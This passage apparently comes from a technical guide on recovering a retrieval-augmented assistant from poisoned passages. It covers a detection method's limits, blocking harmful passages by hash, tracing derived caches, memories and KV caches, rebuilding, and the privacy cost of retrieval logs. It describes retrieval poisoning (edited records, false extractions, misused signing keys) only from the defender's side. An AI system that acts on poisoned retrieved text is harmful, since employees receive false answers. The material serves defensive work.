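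TRACE also depends on repetition, but genuine passages repeat each other too. Its false alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. A single false passage or edited record creates no repetition, and Chen and colleagues say they did not test the method on such attacks. In those cases, an investigator can compare the hashes of the retrieved passages with the signed collection and read the few that remain.

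### Withdrawing the passage and rebuilding

An operator who finds a harmful passage should first block it from the search, using its hash as well as its document identifier in case the same text appears under another identifier. If the operator clears the caches before doing this, the next question could retrieve the passage again and put the false answer back into the cache.

How far back the repair has to go depends on where the error started:

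- If somebody edited a stored passage, the system can cut it again from the verified extraction and compute a new embedding.
- If the extraction was wrong, the system has to process the file with a different extractor or from the rendered page. It should do the same for other files that the faulty version processed.
- If the signed file was false, the operator restores the last good version, revokes the key and reviews everything signed with it since the suspected theft or misuse.

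When a passage is found to be harmful, the system uses the records of each item's inputs to find everything made from that passage, directly or indirectly.

| Stored item | Made from | After withdrawing A |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of A | Passage A | Delete |
| Cached answer | Passages A and B | Delete |
| Saved memory | The cached answer | Delete, or check against the corrected source |
| KV cache of B, computed after A in a prompt | Passages A and B | Delete |
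| KV cache of B, computed alone | Passage B | Keep |
| Report that an employee wrote from the cached answer | The cached answer | Ask the owner to correct it |

Searching these items for the false words would not be enough, because the memory might contain a paraphrase and the KV cache of passage B contains only numbers. The employee's report is the hardest case, because people copy text out of a chat window without leaving a record, and the system may later index the report as a source.

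Without such records, the safest option is to delete every cache and derived text created since the attack began and rebuild them from the verified files. The operator can't rebuild saved memories this way, because they don't come from files alone.

Before the system returns to normal use, the operator should ask the original question again in several wordings, both with empty caches and with filled ones. The retrieval records show who received the false answer, so the operator can tell those people. An employee may already have acted on it, for example by paying for a meal that the company won't refund. But the same records contain everything employees have asked the assistant, including questions about illness or pay. Deleting the records after 30 days protects employees' privacy but prevents the operator from tracing an attack discovered after that.
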